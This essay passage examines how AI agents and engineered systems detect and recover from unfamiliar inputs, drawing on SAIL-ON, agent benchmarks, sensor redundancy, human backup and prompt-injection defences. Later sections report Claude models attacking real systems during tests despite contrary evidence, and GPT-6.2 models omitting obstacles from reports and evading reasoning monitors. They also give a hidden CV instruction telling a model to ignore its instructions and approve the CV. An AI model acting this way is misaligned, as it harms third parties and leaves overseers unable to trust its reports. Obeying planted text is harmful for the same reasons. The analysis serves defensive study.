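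If Langley's underwater vehicle starts to veer right, its performance component carries on with the mission, for example by steering towards objects it has to collect. The monitoring component compares what happens with the vehicle's predictions and registers the veer as an anomaly. The diagnosis component generates possible causes, such as a cross current or a misaligned propeller, and chooses between them. The repair component then corrects the faulty knowledge, perhaps by adding a controller that allows for currents or by replacing the vehicle's model of its propeller.

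The diagnosis matters because the two causes need different corrections. The vehicle could tell them apart by turning round. A current that had pushed it to its right would now push it to its left, but a misaligned propeller would still turn it to the right. A vehicle that skipped this test and mistook a misaligned propeller for a current could end up further off course on the way home.

Langley proposes measuring such agents with a novelty response curve, which plots performance over time and marks when the environment changed. Performance should drop after each change and rise again as the agent adapts. The depth of each dip shows how much the change hurt performance, and its width shows how long recovery took. The changes should come at random times so that the agent cannot anticipate them. Langley also suggests measuring the time to detection separately from the speed of improvement afterwards,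 since an agent could recover slowly because it detected the change late or because it adapted poorly.

### What SAIL-ON's agents achieved

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme used much the same design. Ten teams built agents and six built tests, and the programme kept the planned changes secret from the agents' builders. Holder and colleagues define the main score for recovery, novelty reaction performance, as

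NRP = P(agent, after the change) / P(baseline, before the change),

where P is performance on the task and the baseline is a good conventional program that does not adapt. A score of 1 means that the agent does as well after the change as the baseline did before it. The programme scored detection separately. A trial counted as correctly detected if the agent raised the alarm after the change and not before.

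One of the agents, HYDRA, follows Langley's scheme closely. Its developers first applied it to a version of CartPole, to Angry Birds and to a task in Minecraft, as *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (2023) describes. HYDRA plans with a model of its world that people wrote by hand, and predicts what each plan will lead to. After carrying out a plan, it calculates an inconsistency score,

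C = Σ γⁱ ‖observedᵢ − expectedᵢ‖,

which adds up the distance between the observed and expected states at each step *i*. The factor γ is below 1, so later steps count less, because small errors accumulate over time. If C exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for changes to its model that would have predicted what happened. Each candidate change raises or lowers one quantity in the model by a set amount, and HYDRA keeps the changes that reduce C.

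In *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World*, Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues tested HYDRA in simulated air missions against a ground target defended by missiles. Each campaign had 20 missions, and a change took effect at a random point. The table gives results from the more detailed of two simulators.

| Change | Change detected | Target destroyed afterwards |
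|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles have a longer range | 100% | 9% |
| The target is harder to destroy | 100% | 64% |
| Severe weather blocks part of the area | 94% | 71% |

HYDRA's repairs helped, since the same agent without detection and repair never destroyed the target after these changes. But HYDRA recovered from the changes much less reliably than it detected them, which it did almost every time. The simulator's randomness explains part of the shortfall, since HYDRA already missed the target in about a fifth of missions before the missile range changed.

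In a fourth case, a protected site stood next to the target, and the right response was to call off the attack. HYDRA learned about the site from a news report after a mission and hit it in 5% of later missions, while the agent without repair hit it every time. HYDRA could receive the report only because its designers had added such reports to its inputs.

People also chose the quantities that HYDRA could change, including the areas of bad weather, the missiles' range and the target's toughness. A cause outside that list could lead to a wrong diagnosis. When the enemy introduced new aircraft or changed where its aircraft patrolled, HYDRA often concluded that the ground missiles had a longer range. It then kept its own aircraft further away, which also happened to keep them clear of the enemy aircraft. In the simpler simulator, it destroyed the target in every mission after these changes,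 although only half of its aircraft survived.

An agent can therefore recover with the wrong diagnosis if the resulting plan also avoids the real problem. This is a counterexample to a strict reading of the premise, but such a recovery depends on luck. If the new aircraft had patrolled along the detour, the same repair would have sent HYDRA towards them. The repairs took 7 to 74 seconds on a laptop, but they happened between missions, by which time the enemy might already have shot down an aircraft.

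### Sensors that appeared without causing trouble

SAIL-ON also tested adaptation in homes fitted with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. A program had to use the readings to identify which of 11 activities a resident was doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each trial covered 200 days, and a lasting change began between day 30 and day 50. Holder, Eaves and colleagues used this test in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties* to evaluate OTACON, a detector that developers can attach to an existing program.

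OTACON first fits a probability model Â to the readings from normal days. It then calculates the surprisal of each new observation *x*,

surprisal = −log p(*x* | Â),

which is large if the model considers the observation unlikely. A single surprising observation may be chance, so OTACON looks for a lasting shift in the pattern of surprisal. When it finds one, it estimates the day on which the shift began and retrains the activity classifier on the data since then. To avoid harmful reactions to unimportant changes, it does this only if the classifier's performance has dropped.

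The table shows five of the eight kinds of change, with 90 trials for each. The delay is an average over the trials in which OTACON detected the change correctly.

| Change | Correctly detected | Delay in days | NRP, first 20 days | NRP, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensors switched on | 17% | 103.0 | 1.032 | 1.037 |
| One room's sensors switched off | 17% | 95.2 | 1.041 | 1.045 |
| Data from another resident | 90% | 6.5 | 0.787 | 1.177 |
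| Visitors in the home | 91% | 0.9 | 0.809 | 0.915 |
| Cold triggers motion sensors | 57% | 36.5 | 0.982 | 1.158 |

When the resident changed, performance fell by about a fifth and then rose above its old level, partly because the new data contained more chances to recognise activities. OTACON raised false alarms in at most 11% of trials for any kind of change, compared with at least 76% for a standard method that detects rising error rates, even after tuning.

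OTACON's recovery depended on help, though. Once it signaled a change, the test supplied the correct activity for up to half of its classifications. In a real home, someone would have to provide those answers. According to Holder and colleagues' overview of SAIL-ON, a program that only classifies needs someone to give it the right answers, whereas one that acts gets feedback from the results and can look for more.

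The test in the first row is the closest SAIL-ON came to adding an input channel. The testers kept some sensors switched off, so they always read zero, and then turned on 5, 10 or 30 of them. The old classifier worked as well as before because it had never relied on those sensors. Holder, Eaves and colleagues note that retraining on the extra readings could have improved performance. But OTACON retrains only after performance drops, and its performance relative to the baseline hardly changed.

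A home-automation system with this rule would leave a new carbon monoxide detector unused as long as everything else went well. The detector would also be harder to handle than SAIL-ON's extra sensors, which were of familiar types and already had a place in the program's input.

### How AGNI breaks an assumption

Unlike HYDRA, a language-model agent has no explicit list of assumptions for a tester to change. Singh and colleagues therefore generated their altered computer tasks with AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which finds assumptions by examining how a model solves a task.

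AGNI first has GPT-5.5 attempt a task eight times. If any attempt succeeds, the model reads the transcripts and lists conditions that the strategy relied on but the instructions did not guarantee. These conditions concern what the agent observes, how it can act, what it is allowed to do, and how the environment responds. For each suitable category, the model proposes five small changes that would make one of the conditions false.

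AGNI then builds the changed environment and writes a new reference solution. The new solution has to pass the original test, the old solution has to fail it, and GPT-5.5 has to succeed at least once in eight fresh attempts. The model also reads these attempts, and AGNI rejects the task if an attempt succeeded without dealing with the change or if any attempt involved trying to cheat the test. The final evaluation sets contain 345 pairs of original and altered tasks.

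The adaptation gap is P_base − P_novel, the difference between an agent's success rates on the original and altered tasks. Singh and colleagues also measure P_disc, its success rate when the instructions describe the change but not how to deal with it. Then

disclosure gain = P_disc − P_novel

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap.

If an agent's rates were 90%, 60% and 80%, its adaptation gap would be 30 points and its disclosure gain 20 points. Telling it about the change would recover two-thirds of the loss.

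One of the altered tasks is a small example of an unfamiliar encoding. The agent has to count the log-file lines that contain the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The original files use UTF-8, which stores ERROR as the bytes 69, 82, 82, 79, 82. AGNI converted them to UTF-16, another standard encoding, which puts a zero byte after each of these: 69, 0, 82, 0, 82, 0, 79, 0, 82, 0. An ordinary search for the original five-byte sequence finds nothing and returns a count of zero without an error message.

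In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspicious, inspected the bytes and identified the encoding. It then converted the text and got the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another run, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated its searches and concluded that the words were absent. Singh and colleagues picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs do not show which model is better at such tasks, but they do show that a change of encoding can produce a plausible wrong answer instead of obvious garbage. Both models' training certainly covered UTF-16, so GPT-5.5 went wrong in diagnosing the problem.

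### Recognising a change and acting on it

Average success on the main test set fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. Telling the agents at the start what had changed recovered 71.7% of that gap on average, with a range of 59.2% to 82.1% across the models tested. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and work out what it meant during the task.

To find out where the undisclosed runs went wrong, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each turn in the transcripts. A run reached recognition if the agent explicitly treated something as unexpected, and diagnosis if it identified the changed condition well enough to guide a response. It reached revision only if a new method removed or got around the obstacle.

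| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

The two models recognised changes about equally often. After recognising a change, GPT-5.5 nearly always produced a working revision, while Grok-4.20 did so in fewer than six out of ten cases. Grok-4.20 also repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of its runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5.

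The comparison is not entirely fair to Grok-4.20, which ran without its reasoning mode while GPT-5.5 used high reasoning effort. Effort alone can make a large difference. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on 41.5% of the altered tasks at low effort and 61.9% at high, though Kimi-2.6 did slightly worse at high effort than at medium. GPT-5.5 also built the tasks and judged the transcripts, including its own.

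The transcripts are the most direct test of whether recovery requires a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 completed the task 96% of the time when it revised its strategy after diagnosing the change, and 68% of the time when it revised without a diagnosis. For Grok-4.20 the figures were 64% and 20%, and the other five models also succeeded more often after a diagnosis.

Diagnosis is therefore not necessary for recovery, but runs that included one did much better. The diagnosis may not have caused the difference, because changes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to repair. The difference is still good evidence for a weaker version of the premise, that diagnosis makes recovery more likely. In the log-file task, an agent without a diagnosis could probably succeed only by happening to try a tool that handles both encodings.

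### Training for changed conditions

Ordinary training on computer tasks made a small model, Qwen3-8B, better overall but widened its adaptation gap. Singh and colleagues trained it with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, rewarding it for completing tasks. In another version, they replaced half of the training tasks with altered ones. The last column of the table shows the success rate on altered tasks divided by the rate on original ones.

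| Training of Qwen3-8B | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Gap in points | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| Half of the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |

Ordinary training raised the model's success on both ordinary and altered tasks, and the model retained the same share of its ordinary performance on altered tasks as before. The gap widened because ordinary performance was higher, not because the model became worse at adapting. Training on altered tasks did improve its ability to adapt, and it retained about half of its ordinary performance instead of a fifth.

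That improvement carried over to new tasks from the same source, but much less to a harder set from elsewhere, where success on altered tasks rose only from 2.7% to 4.1%. Developers also had to supply thousands of altered tasks in advance. This resembles the "anticipate-and-train" approach that Lehman and colleagues criticise, although this training covered a broad range of changes and the test used different ones.

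Singh and colleagues also tried to teach diagnosis more directly. They trained the model on both the original and altered versions of each task and required it to label every action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. With a reward only for completing the task, this training raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 37.9%. Adding a reward for new fixes that followed a "diagnose" or "revise" label made the model use those labels after 88% of failures instead of 32%, but its success fell to 25.1% and more of its commands failed.

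Singh and colleagues limit their conclusions to single, curated changes in terminal tasks. They did not test several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended use. They also caution that using language models to build and judge tasks may introduce biases. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the study, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the success rates probably understate what the best agents can now do.

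### Useful information that agents ignored

In AGNI's tasks, the change blocks the agent's usual method, which gives it a reason to investigate. Before a disaster, the usual method may still work, and the agent may come across useful information it was not looking for. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by leaving the complete solution to a task where the agent would probably find it. In two sets of tasks, the solution was a file in the working folder. In the third, AppWorld, it was a command listed in the help text.

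| Tasks | Runs that came across the solution | Runs that opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench: varied computer tasks | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld: everyday tasks through apps | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

According to the AppWorld help text, the command "returns the complete solution to this task". OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B saw this text in 97.5% of runs and used the command in 0.5%. For the software repairs, Engländer and colleagues put "read this first" in the file's name, but this more conspicuous label did not help. GPT-OSS-120B found the file in 95% of runs and opened it in 7%.

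Engländer and colleagues had another model read the reasoning of agents that came across the solution but did not use it. In at least half of these cases, and in nearly all of them in some tests, the agents did not mention the solution at all. In at most 5%, they said they preferred their own approach. The model found no case in which an agent said it ignored the solution because it suspected a trap.

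This does not rule out every effect of training. Developers try to stop models from cheating, and a model could have learned to leave ready-made answers alone without writing down why. If so, ignoring the file was good behaviour and is weak evidence of how the agent would treat a warning.

Two other results make it more likely that inattention is at least part of the explanation. GPT-OSS-120B used the solution in 11% of Terminal-Bench runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. When the experimenters interrupted it as it discovered the solution and asked whether anything it had seen might be relevant, the figure rose to 53%. A reminder should not have changed the behavior of a model that was avoiding the solution on principle, although the model may have taken the question as permission.

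One variation bears on the weak version of the concern, that agents recover less often when the same evidence comes in an unfamiliar form. Engländer and colleagues encrypted the solution and placed a second file beside it that explained how to decrypt it. GPT-OSS-120B's rate of using the solution fell from 37% to 20%. Its overall success rate was 38%, lower than the 44.5% with no solution available, possibly because the agent spent effort on decryption in some runs. The form of the evidence therefore made a difference, even with instructions for reading it. The larger problem, however, was that the agent usually ignored the solution even in plain text.

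Telling GPT-OSS-120B in the prompt to investigate every file it found raised its use of the solution in Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%, the figure given above for high effort. Its success rate on ordinary tasks, which contained no planted solutions, also rose from 40.0% to 44.5%. Agents given a special file-editing tool completed more software repairs but were less likely to look at the solution. Three attempts to train agents to use unexpected information did not change how often they used it.

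These agents used GPT-OSS-120B, GLM-4.7 and versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, all much weaker than the best current models, so the size of the effect today is uncertain. The pattern still matches OTACON's handling of extra sensors. The agents and OTACON both had access to information that could have improved their performance, but no failure had prompted them to use it.

### Real systems that looked like a simulation

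In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them online. They continued although some of the evidence they received contradicted the instructions.

Anthropic's first account, in July, attributed this mainly to the set-up. When the models' search led them to real systems, they treated those systems as part of the exercise. Forkast, a news site, quotes the company as calling the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September, Anthropic had examined four incidents and reached the harsher conclusion that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize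 Real-World Harm*, saw a mixture of flawed reasoning, harmful actions and weak safeguards.

The earlier reading has some merit. Cybersecurity tests commonly include realistic details, so a realistic detail is only weak evidence that a system is real. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its surroundings are real and then sees something that appears in every real system and in half of all simulations. By Bayes' rule, the probability rises only to about 2%. Five independent clues of this strength would raise it from 1% to about 24%. A model that trusted its instructions could therefore reasonably misjudge the situation for some time.

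But a mistaken belief is not enough to excuse the action. Even a small chance of harming a stranger's computer is a good reason to stop and check, because pausing loses almost nothing if the environment turns out to be a simulation. A model that continues despite real doubt has made a bad decision, even if it thinks harm is unlikely. The later judgement is also more credible because placing more blame on the models than on the test set-up went against Anthropic's own interests.

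One way to distinguish the two readings is to tell a model the truth and see whether it stops. The UK AI Security Institute did this after a different incident in its own tests. In that incident, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

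That result favours recklessness over misunderstanding as the explanation in the institute's case. It does not settle what happened in the other four, where the instructions were false and may have partly misled the models. All of these models received the evidence as text, which they could read, so an unfamiliar input channel was not the problem. These cases show that an agent must also give a correct diagnosis enough weight to change what it does, a condition that Premise 4 leaves out. In the institute's test, a clearer signal would probably not have helped, because the model could already explain why the attack was wrong.

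## Spare sensors, safe stops, human help and security

A system that misses or mishandles a warning may still do no harm if something else catches the mistake. The fifth premise is that spare sensors, safe stops and human operators do not catch every such mistake. Each works well under certain conditions, so the premise depends on how often those conditions fail when the evidence is unfamiliar.

### Three sensors and a shared cause

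Suppose a machine has three sensors of the same kind, each of which fails on 1% of days, and one working sensor is enough to keep the machine safe. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail on the same day is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million days. Now suppose that a single event, such as severe icing, disables all three and has a 0.1% chance of happening on any day. The probability of losing every sensor rises to about

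0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001,

or roughly once in a thousand days. A fourth sensor would make the independent part a hundred times smaller but leave the total at about one in a thousand. Ice affected the three airspeed probes of Air France 447 in this way.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes a simple model of it, which splits a component's failure probability Q into an independent part and a shared part:

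Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the shared part is 0.1%, as in the icing example. Components can share a cause of failure because they have the same working conditions, environment, design or maintenance. Even different machines can have a part in common, as at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, when pump packing failed on both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps. Because there is too little data on such cases, the handbook advises analysts to treat them as an uncertainty rather than model them explicitly. A calculated failure rate can therefore leave out the shared causes that engineers know least about.

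The one-in-a-million figure also assumes that the machine can identify which sensor still works. If it follows the majority, two failed sensors that agree can outvote the good one, and at least two of the three fail on about 3 days in 10,000 even if they fail independently. If the machine instead reacts to any single alarm, and each sensor gives a false alarm on 1% of days, it will react to a false alarm on about 3% of days.

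### Different sensors and different models

The case for spare sensors is strongest when they work on different principles. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets a target of one accident per billion hours of driving from hardware, software or sensing failures. At that rate, an average American, who drives less than 300 hours a year, would expect one such accident in 3.3 million years. If two sensing systems had independent errors, each could make a dangerous mistake once in about 32,000 hours, and both would do so in the same hour only once in a billion hours.

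Independence would also make testing far cheaper. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) estimated in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that directly proving better-than-human safety would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images and cost more than a trillion euros. Developers could test independent subsystems separately with much less data. But when Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data, designs and starting weights, the errors of even the most diverse networks had a correlation close to 0.60.

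If two networks each err on 1% of images, independent errors coincide on 0.01% of them. With a correlation of 0.60, the share is

0.01² + 0.60 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%, which is sixty times as much. Special training could bring the correlation down to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks up to five different views of a three-dimensional digit, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better but still did not make their errors independent. These were small academic tests, so the correlation in a real car could be higher or lower.

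Fog, heavy rain and snow can affect both a camera and a lidar, but the two may err in different ways. For example, fog may hide a pedestrian from the camera while the lidar reports an obstacle that isn't there. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that using different sensing principles can often minimise shared weaknesses but cannot eliminate them.

Developers can also add redundancy by having several language models interpret the same signal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one-third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

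A vote among models cannot produce the right answer to a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the share of such questions for 67 models on a mathematics benchmark and found 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% estimate is based on only 17 of 330 problems, with a plausible range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

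A majority vote can also discard a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If only one model in a group can interpret an unfamiliar warning, a majority vote will discard the warning.

Spare sensors are therefore a good remedy for the loss of a channel the system already has, provided that engineers look for shared causes of failure. They help much less when none of the system's channels carries the relevant evidence, just as adding more thermometers does not help a system detect carbon monoxide.

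### When stopping is safe

A safe stop works if the stopped state is less dangerous than carrying on and can be maintained until help arrives. The Ingenuity helicopter could wait on the ground for its repair, and a car on a wide shoulder can usually wait too. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so it needs a fail-operational design, which keeps working despite a fault, rather than a fail-safe design, which only has to reach a safe state.

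*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes a car that detects a steering failure and uses its speed control to stop safely. This protects the passengers as long as the steering and speed control do not fail together. If they share a power supply, one electrical fault could disable both.

A driverless car that stops safely can still endanger others by blocking the road. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars, told Fortune (2025) that these cars generally stop and request remote help when their software can't determine what to do. This is sensible for a single car on a quiet street, but during the San Francisco power cut, stopped cars blocked roads that emergency vehicles might have needed. Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a fault in the cars' software.

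Stopping a vehicle can also lead to its loss. If Langley's underwater vehicle switches off its propellers beside the volcanic vent, the current can carry it into hotter water. Leaving the area first would be safer, but that requires some of the adaptation that stopping was meant to avoid.

Restricted operation lies between a full stop and normal service. A car's braking distance grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the distance to a quarter and gives the software more time to interpret a strange scene. Waymo restricted its cars when it kept them off freeways but let them drive on city streets. Restricting operation works when the operator can identify the dangerous conditions and the system can do useful work outside them.

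Both measures need a trigger, and a home-automation system that cannot interpret its new gas detector has none during a gas leak. Its makers could have it raise an alert whenever an unknown device sends data. This might be tolerable in a home, but if a factory's machines stopped whenever a contractor connected a new instrument, the staff would soon disable the rule.

### Twenty operators and 10,000 requests

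People can often make sense of a signal they were not prepared for. *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach* (2026) describes human operators as the part of a complex system that can add flexibility without making it less reliable. When a single self-driving car cannot interpret a scene, a remote operator who recognises a police roadblock in the camera image may be all the help it needs.

Human help is difficult to provide when many systems need it at once. Suppose a company has 20 operators who each take two minutes to answer a request from a car, so they can answer 600 an hour in total. On a normal day 100 requests arrive each hour, and the operators are busy for a sixth of their time. Then a citywide event brings 10,000 requests in one hour. At the end of that hour, 9,400 are still waiting. Even if no more arrive, the last car will wait more than 15 hours. To answer every request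 within the hour, the company would need 334 operators, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

The company could instead answer similar requests together. If all 10,000 cars request help with dark traffic lights, one instruction could cover them all, and an operator could spend an hour getting it right. But a mistake in that instruction would reach all 10,000 cars at once, making the shared instruction a common cause of failure.

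The event that makes cars request help may also cut them off from the people who answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that self-driving experts suspected a loss of mobile service had interrupted contact between Waymo's cars and its remote staff. Nobody has established that this happened, and Waymo attributed the delays to the backlog of requests. Still, a company that counts its operators as a backup has to plan for the phone network failing. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, of George Mason University, thinks regulators should set rules for how companies use remote assistance.

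Some failures leave no time to ask a person for help. A parked car can wait two minutes for help, but a car approaching road workers at freeway speed travels more than three kilometres in that time.

### Organisations that notice and improvise

Better organisation can help more than adding operators. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) argued that people and AI systems should together form what sociologists call a high-reliability organisation. The idea came from studies of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid, and was partly a reply to Charles Perrow's 1984 argument that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system.

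These organisations assume that they have not yet experienced every kind of failure. They study near misses and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They employ people with different kinds of expertise, who can interpret the same event in different ways. A small group constantly checks whether the system's behaviour follows from its known inputs. Teams practise handling surprises by combining familiar procedures in new ways. Anyone can halt operations, and reports of an anomaly go to the whole organisation instead of up a fixed chain of command.

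That last habit is especially useful for an unanticipated channel, because no one is responsible for the signal yet. If the pumping-station agent forwards a strange line from a new pressure sensor only to the software team, the team may treat it as corrupted data, whereas someone at the contractor that installed the sensor may recognise the fault code if the report goes there too.

Dietterich wanted AI systems to take part in this work by watching for anomalies in their own behaviour, their surroundings and the human team. He also wanted them to know enough about each person's expertise to send a problem to the right one, and to plan as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy. His most controversial suggestion was to give an AI system the power to halt operations if it detects overconfidence or complacency among the staff. A false alarm could then stop a careful team in the middle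 of an emergency.

Dietterich also argued that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be highly reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but also had 2,451 false alarms, 91.3% of the total. Officers at a control desk could check every match, but an officer with a body camera could not do so while facing an armed suspect.

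The case for these organisations rests on their record in industries with long training and strict procedures. Dietterich's note proposes applying their practices to AI but does not test whether they work there. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies the same principles to AI agents, and observes that organisations handle unforeseen situations either by planning in advance or by adapting as they go. Dietterich's recommendation to use several diverse models now looks weaker than it did in 2018. Using diverse models reduces the risk of a critical error only to the extent that the models make different mistakes.

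In the talk *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj (2025) assumes that some AI disasters will happen and asks how to limit the damage. Maharaj proposes human back channels and says there should always be "a working human backup". The talk does not set out a design, but at a pumping station a back channel might be a radio link between staff who can read the gauges and turn the valves by hand if the agent fails.

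Maharaj argues that a working backup makes an off switch usable. If a city can't run its water supply without an AI system, nobody will switch the system off, even when they suspect a fault, because the city would lose its water. Maharaj also wants drills, warning systems and backups at several scales, from the individual to the country. Drills matter because people lose skills they do not practise, and a manual procedure that nobody has tried for years may not work. The expense is a serious obstacle, since a company usually automates a job to stop paying people to do it.

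Human help also depends on what the system reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, cites OpenAI's system card finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. A supervisor who receives an incomplete report may therefore not find the missing information in the model's reasoning either.

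An obstacle that an agent leaves out of its report may be the only sign that the environment has changed. Singh and colleagues' agents recovered most of their lost success when told what had changed, but a person can give this help only after learning that something is wrong. If an agent reports a task as finished without mentioning that a file was missing, that person has no reason to check.

### How prompt injection works

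There is also an argument against making a system too open to unfamiliar inputs. An attacker can use any channel that can change what the system does. The best-known example is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will process.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to check CVs against a job's requirements. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's computer can add hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens, and may follow the applicant's text as if it came from the recruiter.

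Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no such division inside it, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark outside text as data and train models to give it less authority, which makes attacks harder. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

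In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related tricks, adapting their attacks to each one. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had found success rates near zero. Models have improved since then, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resists prompt injection better than its predecessor. However, an attacker can try repeatedly. An attack that works 1% of the time has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts.

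New kinds of input add to the problem. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, notes that attack methods typically keep pace with new technology. A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases will miss the same instruction in a rare script or an unusual encoding. The model may still be able to decode the instruction, using the same skill that lets it read unfamiliar warnings.

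### Reading, believing and obeying

Being open to a channel can mean three things. Suppose the pumping-station agent receives a message from an unknown device: "Pressure critical in line 4. Open valve 7."

| Response | What the agent does | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Works out what the message means | Wasted time, or a hidden instruction in the model's context |
| Believing | Raises its estimate that line 4 is in danger | A false picture of the station |
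| Obeying | Opens valve 7 because the message says so | Control of the valve |

The agent can read the message without believing it, and it can believe that line 4 is in danger without opening valve 7. This suggests building a system that reads almost any input, weighs it as evidence, and takes orders only from its operators.

A language model cannot reliably keep these steps apart by itself, because reading brings the attacker's text into the same context as the operator's instructions, so the separation has to come from outside the model. David C recommends using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that has just read a message from an unknown device could record it and alert a person, but could not move a valve.

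Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built a stricter version in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a program. A second model reads untrusted material but cannot use any tools, and ordinary software checks each action against a security policy. On a standard set of agent tasks, the protected system completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. This is good evidence that a system can read untrusted material and still be strict about which instructions it follows, with a moderate drop in the number of tasks it completes.

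The drawback could be much more serious in an emergency, though. The protected system writes its plan before it reads any outside material, so neither an attacker's text nor a genuine warning can change the plan. Recovery often requires changing the plan, as when an agent finds that a folder has become read-only and has to abandon its original method. A designer can add branches to the plan for foreseeable surprises, but then the protection again depends on someone's foresight.

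Strictness about orders also leaves the attacker a way to influence beliefs. Suppose a burst pipe has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the unknown device would send its warning in 90% of real bursts but also, through error or malice, in 0.5% of normal cases. Bayes' rule gives

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.005) ≈ 0.15,

so the warning raises the probability of a burst to about 15%. If a burst would cost 100 units and shutting down the line costs 5, the agent should shut it down. It would do so on its own judgement, without obeying anyone, yet an attacker who faked the warning would have caused the shutdown.

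A second source of evidence reduces this danger. If a familiar flow meter gives an abnormal reading in 90% of bursts and 1% of normal cases, an abnormal reading would raise the probability of a burst from 15% to about 94%, and a normal one would lower it to about 2%. The agent could make this check before it acts, as long as the attacker does not control both instruments. The calculation again assumes that the instruments' errors are independent, and an attacker will look for ways to corrupt both, which would give their errors a common cause.

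Designers can also require more evidence for actions that could do more harm. A message from an unknown device might be enough to make the agent check another sensor or slow a pump, while opening a valve would need confirmation from an operator. Even responses that look harmless need limits, because an attacker who can make cars pull over can block a street, and one who can generate 10,000 alerts can overwhelm the 20 operators who are supposed to confirm them.

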